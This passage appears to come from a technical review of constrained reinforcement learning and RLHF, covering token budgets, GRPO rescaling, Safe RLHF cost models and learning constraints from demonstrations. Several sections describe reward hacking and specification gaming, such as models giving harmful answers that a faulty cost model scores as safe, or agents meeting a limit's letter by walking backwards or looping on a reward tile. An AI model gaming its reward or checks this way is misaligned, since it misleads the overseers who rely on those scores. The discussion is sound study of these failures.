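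Developers usually limit reward model overoptimization by penalising the language model for drifting away from its original version. A common rule raises the penalty's weight when the drift exceeds a target and lowers it otherwise. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that this weight is effectively a Lagrange multiplier, which means that much of ordinary RLHF already contains a constraint. They also applied constraints to the reward models.

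Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and by then old model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second is 1 if the line has the same intent as the real one, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. To judge quality, they averaged six other measures of overlap and variety.

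Training the model on either the METEOR reward or the intent reward alone made quality rise and then fall. From these runs, quality was estimated to peak at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48 when both rewards were used. This joint peak differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other.

These scores then became constraints. The most successful version keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring both scores to equal their targets. Its multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a score back down if it overshoots. A version that required only minimum scores did nearly as well, though its intent score kept rising past the target.

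Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since the researchers used ten runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced quality. The constrained model also held up better when training lasted three times as long, whereas how well fixed weights work depends on when training stops.

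The ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute. A search that adjusted the targets during training replaced those runs with a single run of twice the usual length, and still did well. But only a small range of target pairs was achievable in this task, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair.

The researchers chose their measure of quality because it fell when training pushed the rewards too far, not because it matches human opinion. The experiment is good evidence that constraints can hold several scores near chosen targets, but it is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the result. The method also needs some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice may mean paying people to judge answers. In Roy and colleagues' game, a designer can simply decide how often a character should look at a marker, but with a reward model, the designer has to find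 by experiment where it stops being useful.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the same idea as a baseline, with a reward model built from a language model. The paper repeated the search for the peak several times and kept the most cautious result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys remedies besides constraints, including stopping training early and keeping the model closer to its original version.

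### A budget for tokens

A program can count an answer's tokens exactly, so a limit on length needs no judge. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer maths problems correctly while keeping the average answer within a budget of B tokens.

With L as the length of an answer, the ordinary Lagrangian method subtracts λ(L − B)/B from its reward. This keeps rewarding the model for saving tokens even when the answer is already well under budget. In a test, answers collapsed early in training to a few useless tokens. Liu and colleagues instead charge only for the excess,

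cost = max(0, (L − B)/B),

while still using the true average length to adjust λ. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 3,000 costs 0.5, and answers of 500 and 2,000 both cost nothing.

A ceiling on λ also ensures that a correct long answer always scores higher than a wrong short one. If training cuts answers off at 4,000 tokens, the largest possible cost is 1, so any λ below 1 keeps a correct answer's score above zero, which is the most a wrong answer can score.

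These are the average results on four sets of maths problems:

| Training | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| No limit on average length | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed penalty on length | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The model with a budget of 2,000 tokens used 52% fewer tokens than the starting model and was almost as accurate. Liu and colleagues changed the budget without retuning anything else, and a smaller budget always gave shorter answers. But every constrained model went over its budget in these tests, the last one by 64%. The models had stayed within budget during training, where the problems were different and answers were cut off at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. A designer who needs answers to average a particular length in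 use would have to measure the average there.

The theory is less convincing than the experiment. Because the cost does not count short answers, the method may converge to a policy that earns less reward than the best one within the budget. The proof bounds this loss at B divided by the maximum length. With B at 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the model could still lose half the available reward.

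Limiting the average length lets the model use more tokens on harder problems. The model with a budget of 2,000 used 3,976 tokens on a typical problem from a hard mathematics competition and 1,556 on one from an easier set. A fixed limit on each answer would have cut off work on the hard problems or been too loose for the easy ones. *Leash* (2025) also starts with a limit on each answer and replaces it with an average, but it does so because the strict version is hard to enforce. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) swaps the objective and the constraint, making answers as short as possible while keeping performance above a threshold, much as Bohez and colleagues did with effort and speed in robots.

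### Comparing answers within a group

Many reasoning models now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the constrained driving model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a turning point for this kind of training. GRPO takes the score of each answer in a group, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It therefore needs no separate network to predict future reward, which saves memory.

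The driving experiment showed that this rescaling can distort the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues also prove by how much. If the software combines the reward and costs first and rescales afterwards, each term's effective weight is

its multiplier × its standard deviation / the standard deviation of the combined score.

Suppose the reward is for brevity and has a standard deviation of 2 within the group. A wrong answer has a cost of 1, and half the answers are wrong, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5. With multipliers of 0.2 on brevity and 0.8 on correctness, the two count equally, because 0.2 × 2 and 0.8 × 0.5 are both 0.4, even though the multipliers were meant to make correctness count four times as much. The standard deviation of the combined score also depends on all the multipliers, so raising one unintentionally changes the influence of the others.

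Rescaling each term separately and then applying the multipliers restores the ratio of four to one. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained problem. If four of eight answers in a group break a rule, the gap between breaking it and keeping it is 2 after rescaling. If only one answer breaks it, the gap is about 3. The same multiplier therefore penalizes a violation more when violations are rare.

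A test in a small grid world compared both versions. The agent had to reach a goal while spending no more than 1% of its time in lava and no more than 1% on a low battery. When the software combined the terms before rescaling them, the agent almost never broke either limit, even though the multipliers were small, and it became worse at reaching the goal. When the software rescaled the terms separately, the agent learned to use the time it was allowed in lava and on a low battery, and it reached the goal more reliably.

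They then trained language models of three sizes on grade-school maths problems. The reward was for short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the final answer was a whole number. One comparison method, GDPO, rescales each term separately but has no adjustable multipliers. The results show the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
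|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, rescaled separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

With either separate rescaling or constraints alone, the largest model learned to give very short answers that were wrong about a quarter of the time. With both, its answers were roughly twice as long and 89% were right. PPO-Lagrangian matched that accuracy, but its answers were longer and it required training an extra network. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for correctness alone, so it can't show how much the reward for brevity reduced accuracy.

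Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, give the method an outside test in which mistakes would matter more. They used 2,428 real cases to build a simulated doctor's surgery, where a language model can question and examine patients, order tests, make diagnoses, and treat patients or refer them to a specialist. Without extra training, Claude Opus 4.7 made the most accurate diagnoses (70% correct) but missed 67% of the patients who needed a referral. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40%, but failed to treat 72% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have managed.

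Chen and colleagues argue that penalties added to the reward let a model trade safety for accuracy. Training with Constrained GRPO gave better results than training without constraints, but the model still did not stay within the limit set in training, and they judged it far from clinically acceptable.

### When the judge is wrong

An answer's format can be checked directly, but another network has to predict whether the answer is harmful. In Safe RLHF's first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, after the researchers added prompts from their own attacks, accuracy was about 85%. A limit on the average cost doesn't correct these mistakes, because the multiplier is adjusted using the same faulty scores.

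Training can also make the cost model's mistakes matter more. A language model trained to lower its cost may learn to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. Gao and colleagues studied the same problem with rewards. A limit on the average cost gives some protection, because training pushes the cost down less once it is low enough. But the reward still favours any helpful-looking answer whose harm the cost model has missed, so the human labels in Safe RLHF are better evidence of safety than its cost scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends testing a finished model with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts, whatever its reward-model score.

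### A bad prompt behind a good average

When a constraint limits the average cost, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, because learned costs can be negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. The paper reports a model whose average cost was within the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the same constraint did not make the model safer, because the multiplier on the cost rises only when the average exceeds the limit.

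Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers can't offset unsafe ones, and require the average of the new cost to be zero. During training, safe answers contribute only their reward, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell. As in the GUARD tests, however, an ordinary multiplier can never decrease when the limit is zero.

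Indicator costs also prevent safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but they don't show which prompts cause the failures. Suppose the limit is 1% and the test has 100 prompts. One model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always gives a harmful answer to one prompt and never to the rest. Both meet the limit, but anyone who sends the second model that prompt gets a harmful answer. People who want such answers can search for the prompt and share it, so the mix of prompts in use may be very different from the mix in training.

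GRPO is particularly bad at fixing this failure. If every answer in a group breaks the rule, each has a cost of 1 and the group's average is also 1, so every answer's difference from the average is zero. Even if the multiplier rises, its product with that difference is still zero, and the model learns nothing about the rule from a prompt on which it always fails.

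## When is a constraint the wrong way to state a preference?

An indicator cost records whether an answer broke a rule but not by how much. This is one reason a language model can learn nothing from a prompt when every answer to it fails. Many things designers want come in degrees. A bus ride, for example, can be slightly more or less comfortable, and no particular level of comfort separates a good ride from a bad one.

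### A comfortable ride

Suppose engineers can train a self-driving shuttle to drive in four styles, and passengers rate each style for comfort from 0 to 10. The operator thinks each point of comfort up to 7 is worth giving up 1.2 trips an hour, and each point above 7 only 0.3. The engineers could write this as a limit (comfort of at least 7), as a fixed weight (1.2 for every point), or as a utility curve that bends at 7:

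| Style | Trips per hour | Comfort | Meets the limit | Score with the weight | Score with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10.0 | 4.0 | No | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Steady | 9.0 | 6.9 | No | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Careful | 7.0 | 7.0 | Yes | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Gentle | 6.9 | 9.0 | Yes | 17.7 | 15.9 |

The limit selects the careful style, which gives up two trips an hour to gain a tenth of a point of comfort. The gentle style is two points more comfortable than the careful style and makes only a tenth of a trip fewer per hour. The weight selects the gentle style, because it still adds 1.2 to the score for each extra point of comfort after the operator has stopped caring much. Only the curve selects the steady style, which the operator would choose. But the curve requires three numbers, and two of them are exchange rates between comfort and trips, which designers find hard to supply.

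The near miss matters less if the shuttle can switch styles and the limit applies to the hourly average. It can then drive steadily for 20 hours in every 21 and gently for the other, which brings average comfort to exactly 7 and allows 8.9 trips an hour. More generally, *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) proves that when policies may be random, the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. Tightening the limit slightly therefore reduces the best return only a little, unless the limit is already close to impossible to meet. The near miss is a bigger problem when someone ranks finished agents by whether they meet the limit.

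A constraint gives no credit for doing better than the limit, and this is harder to fix. One option is to swap the objective and the constraint, as Bohez and colleagues did with effort and speed. If the engineers require 8.5 trips an hour and maximise comfort, the shuttle drives steadily for 16 hours in 21 and gently for the other five, with an average comfort of 7.4. Every gain in comfort now counts, but trips beyond the required 8.5 an hour don't. Bohez and colleagues note that the swap also rules out algorithms that must start from a feasible policy, because an untrained agent can't yet do the task. The swap also works for only one graded quantity. When there are two or more, and none has a natural level, Ramirez and colleagues' advice to keep constraints for requirements seems right.

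### Meeting the letter of a limit

An agent can satisfy a constraint and still defeat its purpose. In Roy and colleagues' game, a character can keep the marker in view 100% of the time by facing it and standing still. The requirement to reach the goal rules this out, but a character that walked backwards all the way while watching the marker would meet both requirements and still look unnatural.

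A weighted reward has the same weakness because it uses the same detectors. Both specifications plainly count steps without the marker in view. The constraint also sets a target level, which makes a wrong level easier to notice than a wrong detector. A designer may well see that a 40% allowance for jumping is too generous, but it is harder to see that "marker in view" allows walking backwards. A report that the agent has met every limit may also discourage people from watching it.

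Limits do have an advantage over a fixed bonus for looking at the marker, which would keep pushing the agent toward whatever the detector rewards. With a limit, the push stops at 90%. A readable list of limits also lets a designer ask, before training, how an agent could pass each test with the least effort. In the Arena, for example, it could stand still, or wait on safe ground to lower the share of its time spent in lava. Roy and colleagues did not test whether designers find more errors this way.

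A constraint can guarantee more when the designer already understands the flaw in the reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a cleaning task in which the reward and the true goal differ, and derives an identity that turns a cap on the cost into a bound on true performance. The identity is specific to this task, and the researchers knew about the gap because they had created it. They also trained with a fixed multiplier, which doesn't by itself ensure that an agent stays under the cap.

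### When no policy meets every limit

Limits can each be reasonable even if no policy meets them all. The office manager requires the can-collecting robot to need at most 0.1 rescues a step and to collect at least 1.45 cans a step, but collecting that many cans takes 0.175 rescues a step.

Each unmet limit raises its own multiplier. A higher multiplier on rescues makes the robot more cautious, so it collects fewer cans, which raises the multiplier on missing cans. With a learning rate of 2, as before, the robot averages 0.123 rescues and 1.415 cans a step over a long run, which breaks both limits, and the two multipliers keep growing by about 0.05 and 0.07 a round. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means its constraint can't be satisfied, so the growth is a useful warning. With Roy and colleagues' softmax, no weight can exceed 1, so the designer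 has to watch the underlying numbers z_k instead.

The warning isn't proof of a conflict. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes infeasibility to either a badly designed constraint or an inadequately trained policy. Its example of the first is an emergency-braking controller whose constraint covers only the next step. The first action satisfies the constraint, but the vehicle can then reach a state from which it can't stop in time. The second cause resembles Roy and colleagues' test of a requirement that an agent takes a very long time to discover. The multiplier would also keep climbing for a while in that case.

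A designer can look for the limits causing trouble by training the agent without the main reward, first on each limit alone and then on each pair. If the agent can't meet a limit alone, that limit is probably too strict or too hard to learn. If it meets two limits separately but never together, they probably conflict. Five limits would take five single runs and ten paired runs, which uses up some of the time that constraints were supposed to save.

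Once the designer has found a conflict, something has to give. Ding and colleagues let training choose how far to relax each limit, at a price the designer sets. If ξ_k is the amount added to limit k, the problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) − h(ξ), subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k + ξ_k for every k.

The penalty h is usually roughly αξ², so large relaxations are penalized much more heavily than small ones. Training relaxes a limit until relaxing it slightly more would add as much to the penalty as to the reward. The limit's multiplier is the reward gained per unit of relaxation. For example, with only the rescue limit in force, the robot's multiplier is two-thirds of a can per rescue, so raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would gain about 0.007 cans a step.

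For the robot with conflicting limits, the designer's choices lead to different compromises:

| How the conflict is settled | Rescues per step (limit 0.10) | Cans per step (at least 1.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multipliers, averaged over training | 0.123 | 1.415 |
| Relaxation, with α = 10 for both limits | 0.146 | 1.431 |
| Relaxation, with α = 100 for rescues and 10 for cans | 0.106 | 1.404 |
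| Rescue limit first, then cans | 0.100 | 1.400 |

Nobody chose the first compromise, which depends on the units. If the manager had counted rescues per hundred steps, the same updates would have kept rescues much closer to their limit. The next two rows again use weights that someone has to choose. A poor choice is at least easy to see, because it produces a new limit in the original units.

The last row uses lexicographic ordering, which ranks aims as a dictionary ranks words. The second aim matters only in choosing among policies that do equally well on the first. People need to give only an order of importance, not exchange rates between aims, which suits a list that mixes safety with style. Without limits, the ordering can lead to extreme behaviour. A robot told to minimise rescues first and collect cans second would never search on a low battery, however many cans it missed. A limit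 on the first aim prevents this, because all policies within the limit then count as equally good on that aim.

Ding and colleagues tested relaxation on a simulated robot that had to patrol two side areas for minimum periods and spend as much time as possible in a main area. They deliberately set minimums that the robot couldn't meet. With the ordinary method, the robot never monitored the main area, while with relaxation it divided its time among all three. The problems were small, and the researchers leave neural networks and learning from samples to later work. A related paper on supervised learning, *Resilient Constrained Learning*, points out that designers can often find out how a requirement affects performance only by solving the problem. Anyone can understand a limit like "at most 1% of the time in lava", for example, without knowing how much it will slow the character down.

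### Do limits transfer better than weights?

A specification is more useful if it still works when the task changes. Ramirez and colleagues argue that limits transfer better than weights, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of everything else in the objective. They give no experiment for this, but the can-collecting robot illustrates the argument. If each can earns one point and each rescue loses one, the robot never searches on a low battery. If the designer later makes each can worth two points, the penalty is worth only half a can, so the robot always searches and needs a rescue every fourth step. A limit of one rescue in ten steps would have had the same effect before and after the change.

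Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that two tasks can have the same limits but no single penalty that makes the right policy optimal in both. When they moved a learned penalty to a new task in a driving simulator, cars broke the limits substantially more often, probably because the penalty was now the wrong size. These results, together with the walking robots whose limits carried over from Raibo to Anymal C, are fairly good evidence that Ramirez and colleagues' claim holds when the reward or the robot changes.

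Limits transfer less well when the surroundings change. On a 200-step trip, a 1% limit on time in lava allows two steps in it. If a new map has a river of lava ten steps wide across the only route, no policy can meet the limit. On a map with a single puddle of lava, the limit has no effect, and the character may wade through the puddle for no reason. Roy and colleagues changed two of their limits when they moved from the Arena to OpenWorld, and they describe their method as one for a fixed distribution of environments.

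The policy may also fail to transfer even if the limit is still right. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, warn that a policy that meets its constraints in training may easily violate them if the real environment behaves differently. Their algorithm trains for the worst case within a range of possible environments and bounds the worst-case violation at each update. The designer then has to choose another number, for how much the real environment might differ from the training one.

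If only the costs change, the agent may not have to relearn everything. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* separates what the agent has learned about the environment from the rewards and costs. A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state. If a robot expects to spend 12 discounted steps on carpet, and the designer adds a cost of 1 per step on carpet, the software can immediately predict a total cost of 12. But the prediction is for the old policy, so it goes out of date as the robot learns to avoid the carpet.

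### What the alternatives ask of people

Multi-objective reinforcement learning can leave the choice until after training. It produces a set of policies, none of which is beaten on every aim by another, and a person picks one. The shuttle's operator would see the trips and comfort for each of the four styles, and could choose the steady one without stating a limit, a weight or a curve. Subramani and colleagues cite Roijers and co-authors (2013) and Hayes and co-authors (2022) for this approach. It works well with two aims because the operator can compare policies along a single trade-off curve. With the Arena's six requirements, the set would be too large for anyone to look through.

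Roy's thesis suggests constraints as a default but uses a multi-objective method for drug discovery, where the goal is to explore the whole range of trade-offs among candidate molecules. It concludes that there is no universal solution to reward specification and that designers have to match the tool to the application.

Preference learning, which RLHF uses for language models, requires even less explanation from passengers, who only have to say which of two rides they preferred. Subramani and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was trained to do backflips using a learned reward model. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to describe in code, and the same may be true of a comfortable ride. However, preference learning needs many human judgements and produces a reward that nobody can read. Subramani and colleagues also point out that most reward models score one step at a time, so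 they can't express goals that are beyond an ordinary reward, such as a quota.

Designers can also write an ordinary reward and have the agent treat it as an imperfect guide to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with grass and paths but no lava. Rewards that treat lava as good, harmless or terrible would all have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the written reward gives no evidence about lava. The robot keeps all three possibilities open and avoids lava when it first encounters it.

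This addresses the transfer problem directly, and it could in principle apply to limits as well as rewards. But, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, it assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study often failed to choose such rewards on a small grid.

Temporal logic suits requirements about order and timing, such as "the doors stay closed until the shuttle has stopped", but writing the formulas takes some training. In the version that Subramani and colleagues compare, each formula is either true or false for a whole trajectory, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true. A ride that just misses the required comfort therefore counts the same as a crash. This makes temporal logic worse for graded preferences than a limit on an average, which at least distinguishes small violations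 from large ones.

### Learning the limits from people

Designers who can't write down their constraints may still be able to demonstrate them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but people who know the area always take the upper one because there is a lion on the lower one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but an agent that notices people giving up reward by taking the longer route can still infer that the lower bridge is off limits.

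Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It assumes a known reward R and models a demonstrator who takes route τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z,

where β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best route, and Z adds up the same exponential over all permitted routes. Suppose β is 1 and the lower bridge earns 2 more than the upper one. If both are permitted, a walker takes the upper bridge 12% of the time, and the chance that ten walkers all do so is about six in ten billion. If the lower bridge is forbidden, the chance is 1. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. Scobee and Sastry tried it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

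That method considers states and actions one by one, so Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that estimates whether each state and action is permitted. They alternated between training an agent under the current constraints and adjusting the network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track, collecting 3 points at each golden tile, but without constraints it stepped back and forth on a single tile and outscored the expert. With the learned constraints, it matched the expert's performance as intended. Constraints learned from demonstrations can therefore compensate for a flaw in the reward even when no one has described the flaw.

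However, demonstrations don't settle which constraints are right. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain that the learned constraints usually forbid everything the expert didn't do, including harmless things. They reduce the problem by using demonstrations of several tasks. A kitchen robot that sees people both make sandwiches and clear tables has more evidence that moving plates is fine and breaking them isn't. Anwar and colleagues found the same fault in two simpler methods when they transferred constraints from a four-legged robot to two other robots. With those methods, the new robots committed no violations but got less reward than robots trained without constraints. With Anwar and colleagues' own constraints, the new robots reached expert level.

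Lindner and colleagues dropped the assumption that the reward is known. They summarise each demonstration by a list of averages, such as the share of time spent speeding and the share spent too close to other cars. If two policies are safe, any mixture of them is also safe, because the costs are linear in these averages. If demonstrations at (2%, 8%) and (6%, 2%) are safe, so is their midpoint, (4%, 5%). The method permits only such mixtures. With just these two demonstrations, it would exclude a driver who never speeds or gets too close, because it doesn't assume that less of either is better.

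They tested this in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection, where they learned constraints from cars turning left or right and applied them to a new car that had to go straight. With about 200 synthetic demonstrations, the car drove safely and earned a high return. Cars trained on a learned reward mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these conflicted with the task. When the set of permitted policies was small, the constrained method occasionally found no feasible policy and fell back on a controller that waits in front of the intersection, which is safe but earns no return.

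The driving results come from five training runs. A larger experiment used 100 random ten-by-ten grids, each with 20 goals and 10 cells that had a limit on how often the agent could visit them. The method consistently produced safe policies in these grids, even when the researchers changed the goals or made the agent's movements deterministic. None of the learned rewards consistently produced safe policies.

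Two hundred demonstrations are easy to generate in a simulator but would take a person a long time to produce. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce the number needed by generating the demonstrations that would reveal the most about the unknown constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) makes collection easier by accepting unlabelled demonstrations from people with different preferences and inferring their shared constraints and individual preferences together.

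Comparisons are another source. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier methods need someone to separate the task from safety, either by supplying the task's reward or, as in Safe RLHF, by asking two questions about each pair of answers. Its own method tries to learn from judgements that mix several unknown aims, as people's judgements usually do.

Learned constraints lose some of the appeal of constraints for task specification. A game designer can dispute a limit like "at most 10% of the time" but not the weights of a neural network. Many methods for learning constraints also learn only hard ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes these from soft constraints, which allow some cost. Looking at a marker 90% of the time is a soft constraint, so a demonstrator teaching it by example would have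 to look away about 10% of the time.

The demonstrators may also set a bad example. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these methods assume experts act optimally and obey the constraints, but people don't always do either. Lindner and colleagues' method includes speeding in the set of policies it treats as safe if even one demonstrator speeds.
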